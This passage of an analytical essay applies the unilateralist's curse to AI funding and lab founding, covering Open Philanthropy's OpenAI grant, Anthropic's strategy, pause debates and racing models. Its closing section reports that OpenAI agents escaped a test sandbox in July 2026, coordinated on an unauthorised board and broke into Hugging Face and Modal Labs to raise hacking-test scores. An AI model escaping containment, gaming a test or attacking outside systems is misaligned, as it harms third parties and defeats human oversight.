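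This defence is in some tension with Neyman's. If only Moskovitz could make the grant, his choice was decisive and he is responsible for whatever it changed. If other backers would have filled the gap, his choice made little difference, but he was not the only person who could have acted. The two defences can be reconciled by separating the money, which others could replace, from Karnofsky's board seat, which they probably would not have used in the same way. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investor in Anthropic, apparently Tallinn, makes a similar argument about that company. He writes that prominent AI founders "have no trouble raising funds", although he mentions one person who declined to invest.

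How replaceable the money was is harder to judge now than it seemed in 2017. People who thought Open Philanthropy had got its board seat cheaply pointed out that its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. A commenter on Hoffman's post correctly warned that donors might not give everything they had pledged. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit received only about $135 million in all. If that total includes Open Philanthropy's grant, the grant made up about 22% of it.

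Another participant in the discussion with Moskovitz compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract serious investors. With $105 million, OpenAI would have a 65% chance of success, and a further $30 million would raise that to 74%. The costs and odds are invented, and Moskovitz thought the comparison was wrong because investors back research labs on a good story and smaller milestones along the way. Although $30 million is small next to the billions that OpenAI was realising in early 2017 it would need, a grant of that size can still affect whether a lab reaches the point of needing that much.

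Hoffman had argued that if $30 million was trivial to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. If the money was not trivial, it scaled up an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous. He wrote in the comments that in a year's time, people deciding where to put resources for AI safety would see OpenAI among the grants and take that as approval. A commenter, who disclosed that she was friends with the person who most closely linked the two organisations, asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed legitimacy, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Neither of them could settle this, but the endorsement was the part of the grant that other donors were least able to replace, because nobody else had Open Philanthropy's standing among people worried about AI risk.

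The seat's effect is also uncertain. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Karnofsky left the board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and she left the board. That outcome is at least as consistent with a gamble that nearly succeeded, since for a few days the dismissal might have lasted, though the grant's critics treat it as proof that the seat gave no real influence.

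### Alone and still wrong

Having the only button removes the curse and leaves the ordinary risk of being mistaken, which is still 16% for an initiative worth −1.

Even a lone decider should not always act on an estimate above zero. That threshold is right only if good and bad initiatives are equally common before anyone looks. Suppose that the true values of ambitious plans in some field average −0.5, with a variance of 1, and that errors of judgement also have a variance of 1. The decider's best guess is then halfway between his estimate and −0.5, so he should act only on an estimate above 0.5. This is close to the threshold of 0.54 that Bostrom and colleagues derive for each of two agents when plans are neutral on average. A funder who believes that most ways of getting involved with an AI lab do harm should therefore discount his estimates for that reason alone.

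A funder choosing among many projects faces a problem much like the unilateralist's curse. If it looks at twenty proposals that are each worth −1, and its errors about them are independent, at least one will look worthwhile 97% of the time. The calculation is the same as for twenty people considering one proposal. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. The project a funder rates highest among many is also the one it is most likely to have overrated. Open Philanthropy was funding several groups that worked on AI risk, and it gave by far the most to OpenAI.

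Independent advice makes a decider less likely to approve a bad plan. If he averages his own estimate with those of four equally good advisers whose errors are independent of his and of one another's, his chance of wrongly approving a plan worth −1 falls from 16% to a little over 1%. If the advisers all share his mistakes, it stays at 16%. Open Philanthropy's consultations probably fell between these extremes. It asked safety organisations and other labs, but two of the technical advisers it relied on to decide which labs mattered worked for OpenAI and lived with the man who would take the board seat.

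### Few actors with high stakes

The reply about buttons compares how likely different people are to err, but a fair comparison must also include how harmful their errors would be. The model can combine likelihood and harm, although neither Sempere nor Neyman did this calculation.

Suppose five people could found or fund a lab, and a hundred could start an inflammatory protest. Each act has a true value of −2, and each person estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each person then has a 0.977 chance of correctly holding back. The chance that at least one of the five wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.977^5, or about 11%. For the hundred it is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. If a mistaken lab decision does k times as much harm as a mistaken protest, and the protest's harm counts as 1, the expected harms are 0.11 × k and 0.90. The lab decision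 is therefore more dangerous when k is above about 8.

The table shows how the figures change if there is only one funder, as Neyman supposed, or if people share some of their errors. In the last two columns, half of the variance in each person's error comes from a source common to the whole group.

| Who could act | Chance of a mistaken act | Cost, in protests, at which the expected losses are equal | Chance, errors half shared | Cost, in protests, errors half shared |
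|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 funder | 2% | 40 | 2% | 17 |
| 5 founders or funders | 11% | 8 | 8% | 4.5 |
| 100 protesters | 90% | 1 | 38% | 1 |

People who have read the same articles about AI risk tend to think alike, and when the members of a large group think alike, its size adds much less risk of error. Shared errors therefore weaken the case against the protesters much more than the case against the founders.

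The calculation assumes that people misjudge a lab by as much, relative to its harm, as they misjudge a protest. This may be unfair to the labs, because very harmful plans may be easier to recognise. If the harm from a lab were four times the typical error instead of twice, the chance that one of five founders missed it would fall to under 0.02%, and k would have to exceed 5,000. This would be reassuring in a field with a long record of successes and failures to learn from. AI labs have no such record, and OpenAI's founders were badly wrong about how close DeepMind was and about their own prospects. Errors of that size suggest that people's misjudgements in this field grow with the stakes.

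For a decision to found a leading lab, a k of 8 seems modest, though this is less obvious than it may seem. A foolish protest makes the risks of AI harder to reduce, so its harm is of the same kind as a lab's, and a first protest that discredited the whole cause could do a lot of harm. Still, a leading lab has more ways to change the outcome than a protest does. Open Philanthropy justified the size of its grant by arguing that OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations devoted to reducing risk. Anyone who accepts that should also accept that a mistake about OpenAI would do far more harm than a mistake about a campaign.

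The grant is a closer case. Open Philanthropy did not create OpenAI, and most of the damage that a critic attributes to the lab would have happened anyway. If only one funder could act, its mistake would have to do 40 times as much harm as a protester's, or 17 times if the protesters' errors are half shared. A 22% share in the early funding of one lab quite possibly did less harm than that.

### Two pieces of advice

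Sempere complained that people advise him to beware of the curse and to build consensus. Neyman replied to the point about the curse that someone who wants to start an inflammatory campaign, and knows that many others have considered it and declined, has a reason for restraint that a lone funder lacks. It is therefore not hypocritical in itself to warn the campaigner about the curse without also warning Moskovitz.

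Building consensus is different, because independent opinions also help someone deciding alone, and they become more useful as the stakes rise. Sempere's argument is stronger here. But he wanted ordinary members to take more risks rather than the funder to take fewer, and the model gives little support to that when a project could do serious harm and many people could start it.

It is hard to say among whom Open Philanthropy would build consensus. Moskovitz has written that he seriously considered handing some decisions to the community, partly because he dislikes having the responsibility. He consulted his former business partner Justin Rosenstein, whose organisation favours choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought it effectively impossible to define the electorate except as the residents of a geographical area or the whole world. Moskovitz could not think of a membership rule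 that a hostile group couldn't exploit. He also noted that Open Philanthropy publishes a good deal about its grants, and that people on the EA Forum regularly criticise them harshly.

However, that criticism comes after the money has gone out, and in OpenAI's case it came when Karnofsky was already joining the board. A funder can hear objections sooner, even without an electorate. Some weeks before he planned to release a copy of GPT-2, Leahy published his plan and asked strangers to talk him out of it. Open Philanthropy could have published its reasons before making the grant and invited objections from people who neither worked for OpenAI nor lived with Karnofsky. Hoffman, for example, already had objections.

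## Founding Anthropic in 2021

Dario Amodei, one of the two OpenAI researchers who had advised Open Philanthropy on its grant, left the company and in 2021 started a competitor, Anthropic, with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first investors. The founders had spent the previous few years making language models larger, and they said they feared what AI might do. They have since written at length about why people with such fears should build it.

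### The argument for being at the frontier

The shortest version of the argument appears in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document about how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls its own position "peculiar", because it thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and develops it anyway, as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", a premise Altman also gave Musk in 2015, Anthropic would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

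Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The worst dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers against a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how each method holds up as models grow. If large models do prove very dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence of it.

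In the same essay, Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It added that it might prefer the change to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts more weight on influence over competitors. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because it depends on how developers behave. A careful company could publish safety methods for others to copy, and could attract good people through its practices until rivals had to adopt them too. He calls this the Race to the Top. He judges the plan by whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be "if we didn't exist".

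### When the value depends on the builder

In the simple model of the curse, an initiative is worth the same whoever carries it out. Anthropic argues that the value depends on who does it, which is a serious objection. The winner's curse in auctions affects people bidding for something that is worth the same to all of them, such as an oil field. When people bid for a painting that each would enjoy to a different degree, a rival's low bid shows only that the rival likes the painting less, so the curse doesn't apply. If AI labs were like paintings, a founder could ignore everyone who had considered starting one and declined.

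But much of a lab's value is the same whoever founds it. Very capable AI is about equally dangerous whoever releases it, and one more competitor speeds up the field by a similar amount regardless of who runs it. On those points, the judgement of people who chose not to found a lab is evidence. Only the care a founder would take is particular to her, and she can misjudge that too. Suppose the true benefit of founders' care has a variance of 1, and the error in each founder's estimate of her own also has a variance of 1. A founder who thinks she is better than average by 2 should then expect to be better by 1. If the errors have a variance of 4, she should expect to be better by only 0.4.

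In a LessWrong discussion, a commenter put numbers on the case for Anthropic. Someone there might think AI has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe if Anthropic builds it and a 30% chance if another company does. Another participant pointed out that the difference counts only if Anthropic gets there first and the others don't then build it as well. Let p be the chance that this happens, and let a be the number of percentage points by which Anthropic's presence raises the risk through faster competition. The total risk, in percentage points, is then

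30 − 15p + a

so founding the company reduces the risk only if 15p is greater than a. If p is one quarter, an increase of about 4 points cancels the gain. The first commenter agreed that the net effect was not simply the difference between 15 and 30. The formula also leaves out the benefits of safety research and political influence, which the commenter had mentioned and which could make Anthropic worthwhile even if it never came first.

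Some participants rejected the calculation altogether. One would ask people to stop building something likely to kill him and his friends, even if somebody else would be more likely to kill them. He objected to imposing the risk at all, so his objection would apply even if every estimate were accurate.

For those who accept the calculation, the exception needs evidence that a careless founder could not supply by making the same claims. It would help to know which sacrifices Anthropic made that its rivals refused to make, and which changes other labs made because of its example. A published estimate of how much it has sped up the field would help most. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, that the essay did not discuss how other labs would react or the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate. Joe Rogero,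 Joe Collman and a third critic said that Anthropic had never published an analysis weighing the risk it causes against the risk it removes.

The claim to be more careful also becomes less convincing as more founders make it. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI. If five labs each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. Anthropic's published claim is weaker, since it compares the company only with developers "less focused on safety", and several labs could truthfully say that at once. But a lab that is more careful than the least careful one also competes with the labs that are more careful than it is.

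### Those who were asked to invest

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had designed an early form of digital money and often wrote about AI risk, declined Anthropic's invitation to invest in its first round, which valued the company at $1 billion. In 2025, when Anthropic was planning a round at a $170 billion valuation, he explained that he had not wanted to add to the risk of human extinction. He also had not wanted to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour.

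Anthropic had invited effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He had also considered that it might want people who would hold it to account, but he recalled that people like him would have invested through a separate vehicle whose manager cast all the votes and was not known for worrying about extinction.

Dai had based his opinion of Amodei's views on a private document, "The Big Blob of Compute". He thought it would be bad etiquette to discuss the document publicly, and he dates his first public mention of the refusal to 2023. His silence is understandable, but it hid the kind of evidence that people should collect under the principle of conformity. A company's investors become part of its reputation, while people who decline to invest usually say nothing, so later investors and recruits see only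 the favourable estimates.

A participant in the 2025 discussion thought Dai could have invested in Anthropic and still criticised it, because his money would have been trivial compared with everyone else's. Another replied that early investors matter much more than later ones, and that most of the early staff joined because safety people seemed to endorse the company. An investor who criticises a company can also expect to miss its next funding round, and has a financial reason to stay quiet.

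Tallinn did invest in Anthropic. He thinks venture capitalists would have supplied the money if he hadn't, just as Moskovitz thinks others would have funded the OpenAI grant. But he also thinks Anthropic's founders did not want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He gives more when his investments do well, and he thinks his giving is most needed if AI progresses quickly.

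But Tallinn accepted that the criticism was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory, which recommends choosing as if you were also settling the choices of everyone who reasons as you do. Dai did not rely on this theory, and said he was very confused about how to apply it to people. Tallinn also thought it plausible that pointing to safety-minded investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. The worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate, and he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky at around that time. Looking back, he could not see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he allowed that the difference might not be visible yet.

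Having to raise money can protect against the curse. Suppose a company that is worth −1 to the world needs five backers, and its founders ask twenty people who judge it independently. The chance that at least five say yes is about 20%, whereas the chance that at least one of the twenty would act alone is 97%. The protection disappears if the founders can keep asking, since they would almost certainly find five backers among a hundred people. It also depends on backers judging whether the company is good for the world, and venture capitalists mainly judge the return.

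### The founders' record at OpenAI

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. Anthropic itself says that several of its founders developed scaling laws in 2019, which let developers predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. The same team led the training of GPT-3.

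According to Ellen, who draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language models as fast as possible without immediately releasing them, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when developers considered a few dozen a large number. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually, but OpenAI's other leaders supported him. OpenAI then began selling access to GPT-3 sooner than Amodei had intended, and it explained the method to everyone else in its papers.

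Ellen does not accept that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models depend on, but its executives did not treat language models as urgent until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI. Nvidia's August 2019 model is evidence that others were already scaling, though GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, was roughly twenty times larger. One reader thought it "bogus" to imply that anyone could have prevented these advances in today's economy.

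Ellen admitted that he had skipped many nuances. He also left out the details of the founders' safety research because he saw no breakthrough in it that could justify the lost time, and his conclusion depends heavily on that judgement. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee also disagreed with Ellen about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy, but did not have time to answer in detail.

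Even if Ellen is right about the acceleration, founding Anthropic may have been the best choice available by 2021, because the founders had to act in the world as it was. But they had helped create a world in which powerful AI was "coming regardless". Amodei had also misjudged how OpenAI would use the lead his team created, so he should have been less confident that a second organisation would use a lead well.

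### Evidence that Anthropic has helped

By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public once Claude was closer to the best available models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. Its published research includes work on Constitutional AI and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Other labs can use both, and many safety researchers value them, but it is hard to know how much of this work would have appeared if the same people had stayed at OpenAI.

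In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards for each model to how dangerous it was. OpenAI and DeepMind soon issued similar policies. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that this does not prove a race to the top, because all of the labs were under the same regulatory pressure. The British government had asked the leading companies to describe such policies before its AI summit that November. However, Ellen says that Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to British and American officials, so some of the pressure may have come from Anthropic. He thinks the policies were too weak and took the place of established safety engineering, so that the influence did harm.

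Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use had worse consequences for the company. It led to a dispute over government contracts and a court case, according to Dubach. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes stick to its principles when doing so hurts its business. But OpenAI took over the classified work, so Anthropic's example did not raise that rival's standards.

Amodei describes how the influence is supposed to work in hiring. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but warns that candidates may cite a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its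 importance.

In the most recent example, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Later that month, a White House accord with leading AI companies recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test that July, which gave every lab a reason to want outside checks.

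### One model after another

Founding Anthropic was a single decision, but the company has since had to decide whether to train and release each new model. A good reason for founding the company does not automatically justify these later decisions.

In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Some people thought it had promised more. Moskovitz believed that it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build the best models it could for research but release only the second-best, waiting for someone else to move first. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's governance, Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression.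 Some employees later said Anthropic had never explicitly committed to this, though it might have been what the company was generally trying to do.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company currently winning the AI race, with a stock market listing in preparation. Anthropic has explained the change in general terms, saying that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

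The test for founding OpenAI, b > c × T, also applies to each release. A company that follows the leader adds little to the speed-up, T, although it still adds competitive pressure. Once it leads, T can grow a good deal, so the benefit of having this builder, b, has to grow as well for a release to pass the test. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The benefit of leading is therefore only the extra influence it brings over following closely. Mowshowitz likewise argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also run its race on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races.

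Few people outside the company could object before a model went ahead. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can choose a majority of the company's board but do not vote on each model. The 2025 governance post doubts that the trust has much practical influence. It says it could find no evidence that one of the trust's appointees, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, cared much about extinction risk. The post relies partly on unnamed sources. The employee who answered Ellen thought it reasonable for the trustees to take a few months to find the right directors.

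Former employees would be well placed to warn the public, but until July 2024 some departing staff had signed agreements not to criticise Anthropic or disclose that they had agreed to this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that Anthropic had been removing these terms, that they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce them. He said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. Such agreements do more damage in a unilateralist situation than in an ordinary business, because they silence the people whose low estimates of the project's value others most need to hear.

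In 2026 Anthropic began admitting evaluators who can check its practices, report incidents and help assess its models. This improves on asking the public to trust the company. But Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", which leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Karpf objects to leaving the AI industry to police itself. Anthropic's earlier written commitment to plan for a pause also offers little reassurance, since the company later dropped it.

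### Who stays and who leaves

Labs select optimists when they hire. Suppose that working at a lab is really worth −1 to the world, and that everyone estimates its value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average −1, but about one person in six estimates the value above zero. If only those people take jobs, the staff's estimates average about +0.5, and they would vote unanimously for the lab to continue. Resignations strengthen the effect. If the least convinced sixth of a normally distributed group leaves, the average estimate of those who remain rises by about 0.3 standard deviations.

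One commenter on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic's founding "truncated" the range of beliefs at OpenAI. OpenAI lost some of the people most worried about AI and gained a competitor. If those who left had found work outside frontier labs, OpenAI would have lost them without gaining a competitor. One machine-learning researcher who gave up capabilities work about a decade ago says it is really hard to estimate how much progress this prevented.

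Another participant in the debate over Ellen's account argued the opposite. They said that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the people left doing the work will care less about the risk, and that this matters more than any delay. This is a good argument for staying at a lab but a weaker one for founding a new lab, because that removes careful people from the old lab and adds to the competition.

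A person can think AI is very dangerous and still think that working at a lab does good. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years, but he stayed at Anthropic. People like him may make a lab more careful day to day, though a staff of such people still has a high average estimate of the good the lab does.

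### More labs founded by leavers

Anthropic was one of several AI companies started by people who had left a leading lab or its board. The table lists some of the best known, though not all of them train frontier models.

| Company | Announced | Founder and former lab | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI | Do safety research on frontier models and raise industry standards |
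| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk, OpenAI | Understand the universe, with a curious AI that he expected to be safer for people |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | Build a safe superintelligence, away from short-term commercial pressure |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati, OpenAI | Spread knowledge held by a few labs and make AI easier to adapt |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | 2025 | Yann LeCun, Meta | Build AI that learns how the physical world works |
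| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | David Silver, Google DeepMind | Build AI that learns from its own experience |

Some of these founders wanted to try a different technical approach, which is an ordinary reason to start a company. Sutskever's reason is closest to Anthropic's. His company said at its launch that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which resembles the plan that Hao attributes to Amodei in 2019. According to Ellen, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all spoke about safety and recruited people who cared about it, then came to depend on large technology companies for money and computing power, and the culture changed.

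The more labs are founded, the more likely it is that at least one is a mistake. Suppose that half of the labs people think of founding would be worth +1 and half would be worth −1, and that five people could start each one. If their errors in judging a lab's value are independent, at least one of the five starts a good lab almost every time and a bad one 58% of the time, so about 37% of the labs founded are mistakes. If six are founded, the chance that at least one is a mistake is 1 − 0.63^6, or about 94%. If only one person could start each lab, 16% would be mistakes, and the chance for six labs would be 65%.

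If each potential founder went ahead only when their estimate was above 1, the share of founded labs that were mistakes would fall to about 10%, and the chance that at least one of six labs was a mistake would fall to about 47%. About 97% of the good labs would still be founded.

The figures are too high to the extent that the founders shared the same ideas and errors. A sixth lab also probably speeds up the field less than a second one did, so a mistaken founding does less harm when the field is crowded. But if the main danger is that some lab builds a system nobody can control, the good labs do not offset the harm done by the bad ones.

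## Calls for a pause from 2023 to 2026

Each new lab makes a halt harder to arrange, because one more group has to agree to it. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. By late 2026 the heads of several labs were also calling for a slowdown, but insisted that their rivals had to slow down too.

### The objection to stopping alone

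A pause is a halt or slowdown in training more capable models. It is unilateral if one developer or country does it alone, and coordinated if all of them do. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk for many years, did not sign the 2023 letter. He later said that the letter called for a global pause but in practice applied only to the leading American lab. He argued that even if that lab had complied, Chinese companies would have kept improving their algorithms and China would have kept building up its chip industry. He also thought that society's willingness to pause was limited and would do more good if used later, when the dangers were closer. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

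He gave his main reason in May 2025, in a comment on the EA Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). He argued that the tighter the race between countries, the less time the leader can spend on safety without falling behind. He compared the problem to nuclear weapons, saying that he favours treaties that shrink arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

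A formula makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose the leading country is L months ahead and pauses for P months, and let s be the fraction of that time the follower loses as well. The leader's remaining lead is then

L − (1 − s)P

A leader that is 12 months ahead and pauses for 6 months keeps a 6-month lead if the follower continues at full speed (s = 0), and a 9-month lead if the follower loses half of those 6 months (s = 0.5).

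A commenter called Larks in effect asked about s. If the other country saw less need to hurry, it might pause too, which would make s equal to 1. If it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips, it would slow down somewhat. Larks also pointed out that after a long pause the other country might be so far ahead that it had more slack than anyone had before. Shulman thought it was possible, but less likely, that the other country would also pause or would gain a commanding lead. He accepted that a copier would slow down somewhat, but expected the gap to close anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it mattered less.

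Holly Elmore, the protest organiser, believes that even a unilateral American pause would make the world safer, because other countries could no longer copy American research and would take longer to find the same ideas themselves. She also rejected the claim that society gets only one chance to pause, arguing that the idea becomes more popular as people get used to it. Neither side estimated s, so the dispute about pausing alone depends on an unmeasured quantity, much as the dispute about founding OpenAI did.

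Amodei had a different objection to the 2023 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause made little sense at that time because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the laboratory work, but governments could have used the time to develop tools for verifying a pause. That work does not require a dangerous model to study, and in July 2026 Amodei signed a statement that the world still lacked such tools.

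The curse could also apply to a worried lab that pauses alone, since it too acts on its own estimate of the risk. If several careful labs considered withdrawing, the one most worried about AI would be the most likely to do so, perhaps by mistake, and would leave the field to the others. But a company that stops loses customers, staff and investors. Those losses already discourage it from pausing, so it has less need to discount its own estimate.

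### A pause that needs everyone

A coordinated pause that works only if everyone takes part has the opposite weakness. It is a spoiler case, like the treaty that any one of five states can block. If five parties independently assess a pause whose true value is +1, the chance that at least one mistakenly refuses is again 58%. With only two parties, such as the United States and China, it is 29%.

Requiring everyone's consent does protect the world from bad pauses. If the pause were really worth −1, it would happen only if all five misjudged it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. But a good pause is quite likely to fail, because any one of the five could block it by mistake.

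A worthwhile pause is much less likely to be blocked if the agreement can survive one refusal. With five parties and a pause worth +1, the chance that two or more wrongly refuse is 18%. The other parties could probably tolerate a refusal from a lab that was far behind, but if a leading lab kept training, it would soon be ahead, and the rest would have a reason to drop out.

These figures assume that a party refuses only because it thinks the pause would do harm. A lab could also think a pause would be good for the world and still refuse, hoping to gain while the others stopped. A conditional promise, such as the one the San Francisco marchers wanted from every lab, addresses a lab's fear of being the only one to stop. It doesn't restrain a party that wants to be the only one to continue, unless somebody can detect and punish cheating.

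### The 2025 exchange about competition

The argument under Sharpe's post was about whether labs hurry because they disagree or because they compete. Sharpe had described a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think it madness to race ahead without safety guarantees, but nobody wanted to urge caution while others went ahead. He thought an immediate pause was neither feasible nor quite justified yet. He wanted broad agreement in advance on which warning signs would call for a global pause.

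Matthew Barnett, another commenter, denied that there was any such trap. He relied on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which faster AI development brings faster growth in consumption but also a chance of extinction. Under this model, society should speed up until the gain from a little more growth equals the loss from a little more risk. Barnett argued that each lab faces much the same trade-off as society, because an unsafe system would kill the lab's own engineers and investors too, and benefits such as higher incomes and new medicines would spread far beyond the winning lab. If the labs seemed to be racing, he argued, it was because people put different numbers into the calculation.

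The person who replied, apparently Shulman, said that leaders of AI companies fear what their rivals would do with so much power, and cited Musk's reasons for funding OpenAI. A company that falls months behind may also end up selling access to its models at a loss while competitors earn 50% margins. Its leader can reason that a disaster would kill him whoever caused it, that his rivals are at least as dangerous as he is, and that a better chance of winning is worth a little more risk. On this account, each lab counts only the risk it adds to what the others already impose, and each addition raises the baseline for everyone else. The least worried labs make matters worse because they would take more risk even without competitive pressure.

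Barnett thought Musk was unusual, and described Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as conventional executives who want market share and profits. He said the unilateralist's curse is mainly a worry when an initiative is truly harmful, and that good projects usually benefit when anyone can start them. If regulators can veto good projects, he said, the result is a reverse curse that blocks progress. He thought most people expect a lower chance of extinction than effective altruists do, or care more about the benefits, and he called this an ordinary disagreement over facts and values.

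His opponent then narrowed the claim. He thought that without competition, most company leaders who expected to build very powerful AI would want to spend a year or two on safety testing as they got close. He did not think most AI companies or governments would want a permanent ban even if they could coordinate, and he did not want one himself, although he put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

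Barnett conceded that competition speeds up AI development, but he was not convinced that it pushes the pace far beyond what is best for society. Export controls, tariffs and future regulation slow development, he argued, and the politicians responsible get the credit while the harm from delay is spread across everyone. If labs wanted collective restraint and only competition prevented it, he reasoned, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone and move as fast as they could in the meantime. To his knowledge, they were not doing this.

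### Error, self-interest and the two together

Barnett's argument about shared risk works only if the head of a lab faces the same ratio of benefit to danger as everyone else, which seems unlikely. Suppose that getting powerful AI a year sooner is worth 1 to an ordinary person and 10 to the head of the lab that builds it, and that dying would be a loss of 100 to either of them. The ordinary person should accept at most one extra percentage point of risk for that year, while the head of the lab should accept up to ten. Even if he valued his life twice as much as other people valued theirs, he should accept up to five. So an honest, well-informed head of a lab who faces the same danger as everyone else could still choose a faster pace than the public would.

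A race between labs can be harmful even if nobody misjudges anything, whereas the unilateralist's curse arises when people who all want what is best for everyone misjudge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five labs and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A lab that hurries adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 1 to itself, but improves its position by 3 at its rivals' expense. Each lab is therefore 2 better off if it hurries, whatever the others do. If all five hurry, their gains in position cancel out, and the five added percentage points of risk leave each with an expected loss of 5. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, but all are worse off when everyone defects.

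People subject to the unilateralist's curse can avoid it by sharing what they know or becoming less confident in their own estimates. Neither would help these five labs, which already know all the figures and need an enforceable agreement instead.

The curse can also start a race, when the most optimistic of five labs wrongly thinks that hurrying would be good for the world. In the original model the damage would end there, but in a competitive market the four careful labs then have a reason to follow. The principle of conformity would restrain the first lab but would do much less to restrain the others, which can correctly say that refusing to hurry would not undo what the first one did.

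Barnett's disagreement is over values. Nobody has estimated anything wrongly, so comparing estimates cannot settle it, and a public vote or law would have to decide.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Barnett's reasoning about shared danger also applies only to disasters that harm everybody. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to improve their scores on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack.

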